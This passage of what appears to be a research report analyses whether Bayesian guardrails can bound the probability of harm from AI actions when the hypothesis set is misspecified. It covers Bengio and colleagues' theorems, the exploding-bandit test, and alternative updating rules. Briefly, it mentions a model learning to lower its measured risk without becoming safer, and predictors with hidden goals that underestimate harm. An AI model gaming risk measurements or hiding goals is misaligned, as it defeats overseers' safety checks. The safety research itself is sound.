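If a model's risk on common prompts carries little information about its risk on rare ones, no one can forecast the rare risk well from common prompts alone. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model so that the line fitted to a small test predicts its worst results in a larger set. In the experiment with optimized attacks, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the highest risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. However, the training needs examples of the rare prompts, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model might learn to lower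 its measured risk without becoming safer.

These methods can estimate very small probabilities because researchers can run the language model and calculate how likely it is to give a particular answer, but nobody can do the same for a bridge or an epidemic. If a harm-blind Bayesian learner supplied the risk scores for actions in the outside world, it would give the dangerous ones low scores, and extrapolating from those scores would repeat its error.

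## Does trusting the most cautious plausible hypothesis restore the safety bound?

A guardrail could use the most cautious hypothesis that the data haven't yet made implausible, instead of the learner's averaged forecast, and block an action if that hypothesis gives harm too high a probability. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues prove that rules of this kind give an upper bound on the true harm probability if the truth is among the hypotheses and has positive prior probability. If the truth is not among the hypotheses, these rules protect the learner in the running example for longer than averaging does, but not indefinitely.

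Suppose the members of a committee have different theories that fit the data equally well, and one unknown member is right. A majority vote on whether an action is dangerous can go wrong, because the right member may be in the minority. But the highest harm probability any member gives is at least as high as the right member's. If no member is right, even the highest probability may be too low.

### The rule for independent data

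The members of a real committee would not be equally plausible, so the first rule, which we can call the weighted rule, uses the posterior. For each hypothesis, the guardrail multiplies the posterior probability by the harm probability in the present context. It then finds the hypothesis with the largest product and uses that hypothesis's harm probability as its estimate.

Suppose one hypothesis has a posterior of 99% and a harm probability of 0.1%, and another has a posterior of 1% and a harm probability of 50%. Multiplying each posterior by its harm probability gives 0.00099 and 0.005, so the guardrail uses the second hypothesis and estimates the risk at 50%. The posterior-weighted average would be about 0.6%.

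For i.i.d. data, Bengio and colleagues prove that from some point on, this estimate is at least as high as the true harm probability in every context. The proof has two steps:

1. The posterior converges to the truth, so the truth eventually has a higher posterior than any other hypothesis. This follows from a 1949 theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob about a truth that someone draws at random from the prior. If the hypotheses form a list, even an infinite one, the conclusion holds for every hypothesis with positive prior probability.
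2. Write P* and h* for the posterior and harm probability of the truth, and P′ and h′ for those of the selected hypothesis. Then P*·h′ ≥ P′·h′ ≥ P*·h*. The first inequality holds because the truth has the highest posterior, and the second because the selected hypothesis has the largest product. Dividing by P* gives h′ ≥ h*.

Both steps need the truth to have positive prior probability. If its prior is zero, its posterior stays at zero, and the second step divides by zero.

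This requirement is stricter than having the truth in the set. A smooth prior over all possible biases of a coin doesn't meet it, because each bias has zero probability. Allowing only whole percentages would give each one a positive prior, but would exclude a coin that lands heads 60.5% of the time.

The theorem also doesn't specify how much data the rule needs. If a rival hypothesis has a divergence of 0.001 nats per observation and starts with a prior a million times higher than the true hypothesis, its posterior stays higher for about 13,800 observations. We can't determine from a guardrail's posterior whether it has passed that point.

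### The rule for dependent data

When observations depend on one another, the posterior may never converge to the true hypothesis, even if that hypothesis is in the set. Bengio and colleagues show instead that the true hypothesis's posterior probability is unlikely ever to become very small.

Let W be one divided by the posterior probability of the truth. Suppose the truth gives the next observation x a probability of p(x), and the learner's averaged forecast gives it m(x). Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior of the truth by p(x)/m(x), so it multiplies W by m(x)/p(x). The expected value of that factor is

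Σ p(x) · [m(x)/p(x)] = Σ m(x) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over the outcomes that are possible under the truth. W therefore never rises on average. By an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, a positive quantity with this property has at most a 1-in-k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. So for any δ, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the posterior of the truth never falls below δ times its prior. If the prior is one in 1,000, for example, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior never falls below one in 20,000.

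The guardrail then uses the group of hypotheses described earlier. A hypothesis is in the group if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total posterior of itself and all more probable hypotheses. We can call this group a *credible set*, although it differs from the usual 95% kind. The guardrail's estimate is the highest probability of harm that any hypothesis in the set assigns. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis never leaves the set, so the estimate is never too low. Unlike the weighted rule, this one works from the first observation.

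This proof also needs the truth to have a positive prior. If that prior were zero, W would start at infinity, and no positive α would be small enough. The designer also has to know roughly how small the prior might be to choose α. Under a prior that halves for every extra bit of description, a true hypothesis 1,000 bits long has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, so a 95% guarantee would need an α below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. With an α that small, the set of plausible hypotheses could include a vast number of far-fetched ones, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions however much data the learner has.

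They also prove a weaker bound that doesn't use the credible set. This bound is the largest product of any hypothesis's posterior and harm probability, divided by δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. With a prior of one in 1,000 and δ at 5%, the divisor is 0.00005. If any product is larger than that, the bound is above 1 and doesn't limit the probability of harm.

### Putting the nearest hypothesis in place of the truth

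Bengio and colleagues remark that, when the truth is not among the hypotheses, those with the smallest relative entropy (KL divergence) can take its place in their convergence theorem for i.i.d. data. They don't prove this, and Doob's theorem can't be used to prove it because it assumes that the truth is drawn from the prior. With finitely many hypotheses, the remark follows from adding up the log odds. If there are infinitely many, it needs further conditions, because there may be no nearest hypothesis or the posterior may settle elsewhere.

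Even where the remark is correct, it changes what the harm bound is about. If we put the nearest hypothesis into the second step of the proof, we get

h′ ≥ h(nearest hypothesis).

The result no longer involves the true harm probability. In the running example, the nearest hypothesis is the optimistic one, so the result guarantees only that the guardrail's estimate will be at least one in a billion, while the true figure is one in 10,000. To bound the true risk, we would also have to know that the nearest hypothesis doesn't underestimate harm.

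The second step of the proof works at any time, for whichever hypothesis currently has the highest posterior. The weighted rule's estimate is therefore never lower than the probability of harm under that hypothesis. This holds for every Bayesian learner, however bad its hypotheses are, but it guarantees that the estimate is at least the true probability of harm only if the leading hypothesis is true or at least doesn't underestimate harm.

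The remark does not cover the results for dependent data. For those results, the substitution can fail even if we only want a claim about the nearest hypothesis. The proof works because the p(x) that weights the average cancels the p(x) in the denominator. If we follow some other hypothesis instead of the truth, the two no longer cancel.

In the coin example with equal priors, if the coin really were fair, the posterior of the fair coin would have at most a 1% chance of ever falling below 0.5%. The real coin lands heads 60% of the time, and that chance is between 11% and 13%, even though the posterior still converges to the fair coin. With α set at 0.5%, the fair coin, the nearest hypothesis, would temporarily leave the credible set in that share of runs.

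### How long the cautious hypothesis lasts

In the running example, the log odds move towards the optimistic hypothesis by about 0.00095 nats per observation. The weighted rule switches to that hypothesis when the odds in its favor exceed the ratio of the two harm probabilities, which is 100,000. If the priors are equal and the log odds grow at their expected rate, this happens after about 12,000 observations. A credible set with α = 10⁻⁶ keeps the cautious hypothesis until the odds against it reach about a million to one, after about 14,600 observations. The table shows the harm probability that each method gives.

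| Observations | Averaged forecast | Weighted rule | Credible set, α = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 120 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 13,000 | 1 in 690 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

For the first 12,000 observations, both cautious rules give exactly the right answer, while the averaged forecast becomes thousands of times too low. This helps a learner with limited data. But when each rule stops using the cautious hypothesis, its estimate immediately falls by a factor of 100,000.

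When the weighted rule abandons the cautious hypothesis also depends on luck, which the expected figures don't show. Until the first catastrophe, the log odds rise by about 0.0021 nats per observation, more than twice the average rate. If the ordinary observations contribute their expected amount, the rule will switch to the optimistic hypothesis after about 5,500 observations without a catastrophe. There is a 58% chance that the learner's first 5,500 observations include no catastrophe, so the switch is more likely than not to happen before the first one. That catastrophe would then make the rule return to the cautious hypothesis for a while.

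Making α smaller keeps the cautious hypothesis in the set longer, but each tenfold reduction adds only about 2,400 observations. To keep it there for a million observations, α would have to be about 10⁻⁴¹². If the cautious hypothesis were true, a single fixed α could keep it in the set forever with high probability.

The bridge example shows a similar delay. With a 1% limit on risk, the averaged forecast let the 45-tonne lorry onto the bridge after about 7,800 lighter vehicles had crossed. The weighted rule would keep the lorry off until about 26,000 had crossed, and a credible set with α = 10⁻⁶ would keep it off until about 28,000 had.

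An improbable hypothesis may also be hard to find in a large set. Bengio and colleagues note that approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. A guardrail that searched by drawing hypotheses at random from the posterior would need about three million draws for a 95% chance of finding a cautious hypothesis with a posterior probability of one in a million. They suggest training a neural network to search for such hypotheses.

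### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules in the game described earlier, in which the rewards of ten actions all depend on one hidden list of ten zeros and ones. They call it the *exploding bandit*, because a reward above a threshold makes the machine explode and ends the episode. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every action. They ran 10,000 episodes and varied the highest harm probability at which the guardrail allowed an action.

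| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| True harm probability ("cheating") | Almost no explosions at low limits, many at a limit of 10% |
| Averaged forecast | No explosions at low limits; frequent explosions and generally less reward than cheating at higher ones |
| Weighted rule | Few explosions, little reward |
| Credible set, α near 0 | Few explosions, little reward |
| Credible set, α near 1 | Frequent explosions, because it rejects few actions |

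Even the cheating guardrail does badly at a limit of 10%, because risks add up over an episode. Taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. For intermediate values of α, the credible set did slightly better than the averaged forecast in some cases and slightly worse in others.

The cautious rules earned little because they treated every list as plausible at the start. All 1,024 lists are equally probable at first, and one consists entirely of ones. Under that list, every action has the highest average reward, and therefore the highest risk, that any list allows. With a limit of 10%, both the weighted rule and a credible set with a small enough α would block every action with more than two of the ten features. In about 57% of episodes, all ten actions have more than two, so the episode would end before the learner had acted or learned anything.

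The experiment also measured how often the credible set's estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the high overall rate came from less dangerous actions. When an action's true harm probability was 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. Since the true list has a prior of one in 1,024, the theorem's 95% guarantee applies only when α is below about 0.00005.

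The true list is always among the 1,024 hypotheses, so the experiment doesn't test misspecification. A modified experiment could test it by making the reward also depend on combinations of features, while the learner still assumed that each feature counted separately.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a test of this sort for a different kind of safety certificate, which doesn't use Bayes' rule. The certificate gives a lower limit on the chance that three components all succeed, when each succeeds 60% of the time. The method fits a Gaussian model to the records, and the limit is supposed to hold in 95% of repeated experiments. When the model was correct, the limit held in 94% to 96% of them at every sample size. When the model was wrong but the data looked the same in every statistic it uses, the limit held in 36% of experiments with 250 records and 1% with 2,000.

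The model in that test uses only how often each component succeeds and how the components are related in pairs. Even if every pair among three such components looks independent, the chance that all three succeed can be anywhere from 12% to 28%. More records narrow the range of uncertainty around the model's answer, so if that answer is wrong, the range becomes less likely to include the true value.

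### Safety relative to the posterior

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes the Scientist AI, a system that would use a predictor that approximates the Bayesian posterior. The paper mainly addresses another danger, that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals. It groups all possible predictors by their training loss, which measures how far each one is from the posterior. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can raise such a share.

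Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because a predictor with a harmful goal would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training rewards that. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to make 100 wrong safety judgments about each of 100 users before all of them were seriously harmed. If 1% of the predictors in a group made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. They stress that these figures are illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

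A false hypothesis, however, can cause coordinated errors without any hidden goal. One mistaken belief about the strength of a bridge makes it seem safe for every heavy lorry to cross. If the posterior assigns high probability to that belief, a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will make the same errors. The theorem doesn't count such a predictor as dangerous if the posterior assigns negligible probability to harm, because its definition of "dangerous" uses the posterior's probabilities.

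Suppose releasing an answer raises the risk of a disaster from one in a million to 50%, but the new risk is two in a million under the posterior. The true log odds of disaster rise by 13.8, while the posterior log odds rise by 0.7. A guardrail that withholds answers when the predicted increase in log odds is at least 1 would release this one.

The paper acknowledges this limit. Its safety argument separately requires that a guardrail using the exact posterior be safe enough over a whole deployment, which the paper says must be checked or assumed for each kind of harm. But this requirement also measures safety with the posterior's probabilities, so a posterior that fails to predict the harm could still satisfy it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit that leads the project, likewise describes the result as a formal case that rests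 on assumptions and doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes.

Bengio and colleagues make misspecification less likely in principle by letting hypotheses use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific model. On this basis, they assume that at least one hypothesis is a correct model of the world and that every hypothesis has positive prior probability. If we grant this, the ideal posterior is not misspecified, though too little data or a bad prior can still make it wrong.

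More computing power would bring the predictor closer to the ideal posterior. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, sees this as a major attraction, because such a system could become safer as it becomes more powerful. But getting closer to the posterior helps only if the posterior is right about harm. In the running example, the learner calculates its posterior exactly and is still wrong about harm by a factor of 100,000.

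The later guardrail does help a cautious hypothesis when the background risk is low. It compares the odds of harm from acting with the odds of harm from doing nothing, so even a small chance of disaster stands out. Suppose the bridge has a one-in-a-million risk of collapse when the gate stays shut, and the gate opens only if letting the lorry through would raise the log odds of collapse by less than 1. The averaged forecast would then keep the gate shut for about 25,000 vehicles, almost as long as the weighted rule. With a background risk of 1%, the gate would stay shut for only about 6,700.

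### A bound that wears out

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note submitted to the forum LessWrong, argues that misspecification, where the truth is missing from the set of hypotheses, removes the safety guarantee entirely, with "no graceful degradation". (The forum's automatic filter rejected the note under a rule against work that a language model wrote or edited.) The claim is correct about the theorems as Bengio and colleagues state them. However, a small change to the proof for dependent data gives a weaker guarantee that doesn't require the truth to be in the set.

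For any hypothesis, let L be its total log loss so far minus that of the truth. Ville's inequality also applies to the probability that the learner's averaged forecast gave to all the data, divided by the probability under the truth. It follows that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at all times

posterior of the hypothesis ≥ δ · prior · e^(−L).

If the hypothesis is true, L is zero and the bound reduces to the original result. L tends to grow when the hypothesis is false, which lowers the guaranteed minimum. But a false hypothesis that never underestimates harm is still in the credible set as long as L stays below ln(δ · prior/α), and the guardrail's estimate is then at least the true harm probability.

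For the cautious hypothesis, with a prior of one half, δ at 5% and α at 10⁻⁶, that limit is 10.1 nats. The hypothesis loses an average of 0.003 nats per observation to the truth, so the guarantee lasts for about 3,400 observations. The hypothesis typically stays in the set for much longer, about 14,600 observations, because the optimistic hypothesis is also false and loses nats to the truth too. The bound degrades gradually, and better hypotheses make it last longer. But it isn't enough for a guardrail that has to run indefinitely, and nobody can calculate L without knowing the truth.

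The LessWrong note also argues that the guarantee is circular. To check that the truth is among the hypotheses of a system in open-ended use, we would have to check that its model of the world is adequate, which is the original safety problem. This argument is persuasive for a system that models the whole world, but less so for a narrow task, where designers may know that one hypothesis on a list is right without knowing which. In the exploding bandit, the theorem gives a bound on harm when designers have that kind of knowledge.

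Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid needing one complete true model. They point out that a full explanation of the data would usually be too large to work with, and suggest seeking bounds that require only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. This targets the right weakness, since the cautious hypothesis in the running example loses only because it must also describe ordinary data. The 2025 version of their paper leaves such bounds to future work.

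The existing proof covers one simple case, in which each partial hypothesis gives only the probability of harm in each context and the learner updates only on whether harm occurred. If one of these hypotheses has positive prior probability and is right in every context that comes up, the terms in the proof cancel as before, regardless of how the contexts arise. An engineer could then bound the risk of a collapse without a correct model of the traffic.

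At least one partial hypothesis would still have to be exactly right about harm, and the data would have to record harm reliably. The learner would also ignore indirect evidence, such as how far the bridge bends under light loads. A hypothesis that covers the bending could use that evidence, but it would have to be right about the bending too. Someone would also have to decide which observations each hypothesis must explain.

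## Can a different updating rule keep the cautious hypotheses?

The cautious hypothesis drops out of the credible set because the log odds against it keep growing as long as data arrive. A learner could slow that growth by giving the data less weight than Bayes' rule does. It could also score hypotheses only on harm, or keep the posterior unchanged and widen the harm probability computed from it. Most of these changes would help in the running example, but they would usually cause more false alarms or slower learning.

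### Giving the data less weight

A *learning rate* η (the Greek letter eta) changes Bayes' rule to

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η,

where ∝ means "proportional to". Every observation then moves the log odds by η times the usual amount. With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner never learns anything.

SafeBayes, which Grünwald and van Ommen propose as a repair for their failed regressions, chooses η from the data. It tries values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the observations in order. Before each observation, it computes the posterior from the earlier data, then averages the hypotheses' log losses on that observation, weighted by the posterior. It picks the η with the smallest total of these averages.

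This is never smaller than the log loss of the averaged forecast. The gap is small when the hypotheses with most of the weight agree, and large when the averaged forecast scores well only because it combines hypotheses that disagree, which was the problem in the regressions. SafeBayes ignores the improvement that comes from combining them. In the regressions with the wrong noise assumption, it usually chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted far better than Bayes' rule. When the assumption was right, it predicted only slightly worse.

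SafeBayes probably wouldn't keep the cautious hypothesis. The total it minimises is smallest, on average, when the posterior moves quickly to the optimistic hypothesis, which has the lowest expected log loss, so there is little reason to slow the updating. Even with η fixed at 0.4, a credible set with α at one in a million would lose the cautious hypothesis after about 36,000 observations instead of 14,600. Grünwald and van Ommen want the learner to do as well as the nearest hypothesis on the tasks that hypothesis is suited for, such as predicting averages in a linear regression, but the optimistic hypothesis is not suited for forecasting harm.

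Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, describe a rule under which the posterior never concentrates, however much data the learner sees. Bayes' rule assumes that one of the hypotheses produced exactly the data we have. They assume instead that it produced some ideal data we never see, and that our data are a slightly corrupted version, within an unknown KL divergence of the ideal. If the designer expects that divergence to be about 1/c and gives it an exponential distribution, the result is approximately Bayes' rule with a learning rate of

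η = 1/(1 + n/c).

After n observations the learner behaves as if it had seen n/(1 + n/c) of them, a number that approaches c but never exceeds it.

Their simplest example is a test of whether a coin is fair. Suppose we want to tolerate errors that shift the share of heads by about two percentage points. Their formula then gives c = 1/(2 × 0.02²), or 1,250. If 51% of the recorded tosses are heads, the ordinary posterior eventually rejects the fair coin, but the *coarsened posterior* continues to favour it. At 56%, both eventually reject it.

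The next table applies the method to the running example with c = 5,000, equal priors and log odds at their expected values.

| Observations | Odds for the optimistic hypothesis, Bayes | The same, coarsened | Averaged harm forecast, coarsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 115 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 1 in 117,000 |
| 20,000 | 170 million to 1 | 44 to 1 | 1 in 455,000 |
| 100,000 | 10⁴¹ to 1 | 92 to 1 | 1 in 925,000 |
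| No limit | No limit | 115 to 1 | 1 in 1.2 million |

At odds of 115 to 1, the cautious hypothesis still has 0.9% of the posterior, so it stays in the credible set permanently and the weighted rule keeps using it. Chance also has less effect as n grows, because chance variation in the log odds grows like √n while the learning rate falls like 1/n. But the averaged forecast is still more than 100 times too low, so coarsening is of little use here without one of the cautious guardrails.

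A cap of 5,000 is also high by Miller and Dunson's own reasoning, because it corresponds to an expected divergence of 0.0002 nats and even the nearest hypothesis is ten times that far from the truth. The designer doesn't know the right divergence. One who did would choose a cap of about 490, and the odds would then stop at 1.6 to 1 and the averaged forecast at one in 26,000.

### What the cap costs

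Coarsening protects hypotheses that are near the truth, whether or not their caution is justified. An alarmist hypothesis might describe ordinary data as well as the optimistic one but put the probability of harm at one in 410, about 24 times too high. Its total divergence would be 0.003 nats, the same as the cautious hypothesis's, so it would stay in the credible set just as long. A guardrail that uses the highest harm probability in the set would then use the alarmist hypothesis's estimate.

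The problem is worse in rare contexts. Suppose a harmless action comes up once in 10,000 observations, and one hypothesis makes the same predictions as the optimistic one about everything else but assigns a 99.9999% probability to this action causing harm. It loses 13.8 nats each time the action turns out to be harmless. Averaged over all observations, that is 0.0014 nats, so with a cap of 5,000 the total can't exceed about 7 nats. The credible set keeps hypotheses that have lost up to 13.8 nats, so the guardrail would still block the action after a million harmless trials.

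The cap also weakens the evidence from catastrophes. With a cap of 5,000, one catastrophe after a million observations would multiply the odds in favour of the cautious hypothesis by 1.06 instead of 100,000.

The cap can also stop the learner from ever favouring the true hypothesis. Bayes' rule eventually favours that hypothesis even if someone adds it with a prior of one in a million. Under the cap, its advantage over the optimistic hypothesis can never exceed 10.3 nats, and it needs 13.8 to overcome the prior.

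Miller and Dunson accept that a coarsened posterior is too spread out if the data turn out to be cleaner than expected. *Coarsened Bayesian VARs* (2023), which applies the method to a family of time-series models, adds that a learner with too low a cap will probably underestimate how complex the right model is. The cap also distorts the forecast of a learner that estimates the probability of harm separately and would otherwise get it right. With a uniform prior and a cap of 5,000, that forecast settles at 3 in 10,000 rather than the true 1 in 10,000. The error is on the side of caution, but no amount of data will remove it.

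### Moving part of the way towards the Bayesian answer

There is another way to slow down, and it has a different destination. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a learner that follows the rule

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update.

The weight γ (gamma) shrinks as observations accumulate, but slowly enough that its values add up to infinity, as with 1/n or 1/√n. If the data are i.i.d. with finitely many possible outcomes, and there are finitely many hypotheses that all allow every outcome, the learner's forecast provably converges to a weighted average of the hypotheses. This average, or *mixture*, is the one nearest the truth in KL divergence.

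If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a Bayesian learner that considers only a fair coin and an 80% coin ends up forecasting a 50% chance of heads. A learner that follows this rule ends up with two thirds of its belief on the fair coin and one third on the other, so it forecasts exactly 60%.

Bervoets and colleagues point out that a learning rate doesn't have this effect, because it rescales the log odds, which still grow without limit in favour of the nearest hypothesis. Coarsening avoids this only because its learning rate falls towards zero for old observations as well as new ones. Their rule instead averages the probabilities themselves. Suppose the cautious hypothesis is down to 1%. One catastrophe would make a Bayesian almost certain of it, so the rule adds nearly γ to its weight. An uneventful observation can remove only a small share of the remaining weight, so the losses shrink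 much faster than the gains as the weight falls.

In the running example, the nearest mixture gives the cautious hypothesis at least about 3% of the weight, whatever mistakes the two hypotheses make about ordinary data. This keeps the harm forecast above roughly one in 320,000. If their mistakes are small and unrelated to one another, the cautious hypothesis gets about 28% of the weight and the forecast settles near one in 35,000. That is still 3.5 times too low, but much closer to the true rate than the one in a billion that Bayes' rule reaches. Getting this result doesn't require choosing a cap or guessing a divergence.

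Shrinking γ over time makes learning slow. With γ = 1/n, the weights for the first million observations add up to about 14, so together they move the learner's beliefs roughly as far as 14 observations would at full strength. With γ = 1/√n, they count for about 2,000. Another option is to use a small constant γ. Beliefs may then never settle, but Bervoets and colleagues prove that, as γ gets smaller, beliefs stay close to the best mixture nearly all the time.

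The rule also needs catastrophes in the data. If the two hypotheses about the bridge make the same mistake about vehicle speeds, the mixture nearest the truth on light traffic puts all its weight on the optimistic one. The cautious one then loses its weight as before, but more slowly.

Better forecasts don't always mean better beliefs about which hypothesis is right. In one of the paper's examples, a signal is "high" two thirds of the time in the true state of the world, but the learner thinks the figure is 90% in that state and 10% in the alternative. Bayes' rule becomes certain of the true state, while the other rule gives it a probability of only 71%. If we swap the learner's two figures, Bayes' rule becomes certain of the wrong state, while the other rule still gives the true state 29%.

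Bervoets and colleagues' rule is designed to find the mixture with the best log loss, which is in some tension with SafeBayes, since SafeBayes does not reward mixtures. Finding the best mixture seems to be the better aim for a harm probability, at least in this example, but it wouldn't be for every question.

### Scoring hypotheses only on harm

Bayes' rule can also be written as

posterior ∝ prior × e^(−total log loss),

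and nothing in this formula forces us to use log loss. Jewson reviews a large family of methods that put some other loss in its place. The posterior then generally concentrates on the hypothesis that does best by the new measure.

Suppose the learner in the running example updates only on whether harm occurred. After 20,000 observations, the cautious hypothesis is ahead by about 21 nats on average, as with the censored score. The whole lead comes from the two catastrophes we expect by then. One catastrophe puts the cautious hypothesis ahead by about 13,500 to 1, whereas under Bayes' rule it typically takes four.

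In 13.5% of runs, however, the first 20,000 observations include no catastrophe, and the odds then favour the optimistic hypothesis by about 7 to 1. A learner that counts only harm has no other evidence to use. If a catastrophe happened once in a million observations, 98% of runs would have none in the first 20,000.

Light traffic no longer affects the bridge learner's odds, so the count of lorries can't mislead it, but it also can't learn anything from how far the bridge bends.

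A compromise is to keep the ordinary log loss and add a penalty for errors about harm. In the running example, the harm part of the loss needs a weight of about 1.9 to put the cautious hypothesis ahead on average, so counting it twice is just enough. The weight needed depends on how much better the optimistic hypothesis describes ordinary data, so a designer can't choose it in advance with any confidence.

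Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier (2019), in *Focused Bayesian Prediction*, tested updating on a tail-focused score. They simulated financial returns with changing volatility and a lopsided distribution, and gave three learners the same simple, false model with normally distributed errors. One learner used Bayes' rule. The other two used censored log scores, one focused on the lowest 10% of returns and the other on the highest 10%. The table gives average losses over 2,000 new observations; lower is better.

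| Learner updates on | Loss on all returns | Loss for the lowest 10% | Loss for the highest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All returns (Bayes' rule) | 1.36 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| The lowest 10% | 1.44 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| The highest 10% | 3.01 | 1.42 | 0.24 |

Each learner did best on the score it had trained on, as the theory predicts. But the one that focused on the highest returns gained only 0.03 nats on them. It lost 1.65 nats overall, and its forecasts of very low returns became far worse than the Bayesian learner's. Focusing on one kind of disaster may therefore make a learner worse at predicting another. A learner could avoid some of this by keeping two posteriors, one for ordinary questions and one for questions about harm.

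Loaiza-Maya and colleagues also found that focusing on the tails improved estimates of how large losses might be for a US dollar index and the S&P 500 stock index. These results are useful, but each tail in the table contains one observation in ten, and a learner that updates on catastrophes has only a thousandth as many informative observations.

Some replacements for log loss would make the problem worse. Many of the losses in Jewson's review protect the learner from outliers by limiting the penalty when something happens that was nearly impossible under a hypothesis. This is sensible if the outliers are recording errors. But every catastrophe is an outlier under the optimistic hypothesis, so these losses would penalize that hypothesis too lightly when one occurs.

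### Widening the final answer

The learner could also keep Bayes' rule but allow for error in its output. In *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, Van Oosten and Wang (2026) suggest drawing a ball around each hypothesis and using the worst case in the ball. The ball contains every distribution within a chosen KL divergence of the hypothesis, called the radius. If the radius is at least the divergence between the truth and the nearest hypothesis, that hypothesis's ball contains the truth. Once the posterior has settled there, the worst case can't be better than the truth, so the learner won't underestimate the risk.

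For a single event, the worst case is the highest probability p for which kl(p, q) is at most the radius, where q is the probability the hypothesis assigns to the event. The next table uses a true harm probability of one in 10,000.

| Radius in nats | Worst case around the optimistic hypothesis | Worst case around the cautious hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0005 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
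| 0.001 | 1 in 10,500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 0.00205 | 1 in 5,400 | 1 in 790 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 270 |

Setting the radius to 0.00205 nats, the optimistic hypothesis's actual divergence, raises that hypothesis's harm probability from 10⁻⁹ to 1.84 × 10⁻⁴, safely above the true probability. This works even if the cautious hypothesis is not in the set. It would therefore also help a learner that considers only normal distributions, if the designer knew a large enough radius.

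That condition is hard to meet because the data can't put an upper limit on the divergence the radius has to cover. Van Oosten and Wang treat the radius as a measure of how much the decision-maker fears misspecification. The table shows that a radius of half the actual divergence would be too small here.

A radius large enough to be safe also makes it impossible to show that any event is very unlikely. With a radius of 0.00205, an event to which a hypothesis assigns a probability of one in a billion gets a worst-case probability of one in 5,400, even if one in a billion is correct. The worst case falls below one in a million only if the hypothesis assigns the event a probability below about 10⁻⁸⁹⁷.

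Rare contexts are again the more serious problem for a guardrail. The radius limits the error averaged over all observations, so in the worst case all of the allowed error can fall in one context. For example, a context might come up less than once in about 6,700 observations, and the hypothesis might give a one-in-a-million risk of harm there. Even if we know exactly how common the context is, the ball still contains a world in which harm always occurs there. The worst-case risk is therefore 100%, and the guardrail would block every action in that context.

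If a hypothesis gives harm a probability of exactly zero, the method fails in the opposite direction. Every distribution in which harm is possible is then infinitely far from that hypothesis, so the worst-case probability of harm stays at zero however large the radius. Requiring every hypothesis to give harm at least some small minimum probability would prevent this.

The order of the steps also matters. In 2023, Shapiro and colleagues proposed finding the worst case for each hypothesis and then averaging the results over the posterior. Van Oosten and Wang object that this makes a learner less cautious when its beliefs are more spread out. At the start of the running example, with equal priors and a radius of 0.00205, averaging the two worst cases gives a probability of one in 1,400, while averaging the hypotheses first and then finding the worst case gives one in 1,000.

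### Tests on extreme events

No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply SafeBayes, coarsened posteriors or KL-radius adjustments to events as rare as the catastrophe in the running example. Jewson's 2026 review mentions none, and Van Oosten and Wang illustrate their model with two-asset portfolios. This report's figures for these methods come from applying their formulas to an invented example.

The closest recent test concerns training rather than updating a posterior. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to forecast UK wind speeds, from simple families of distributions to neural networks that generate samples. With the usual losses, none of them gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds, not even the more flexible ones. The researchers then added either a tail-weighted score or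 a direct penalty for miscalibration in the tail.

Changing the loss in this way could make forecasts of extreme winds more reliable, but it made forecasts of ordinary winds less reliable. Training on the tail can therefore reduce this kind of error in real forecasts, at least when the data contain extreme events.
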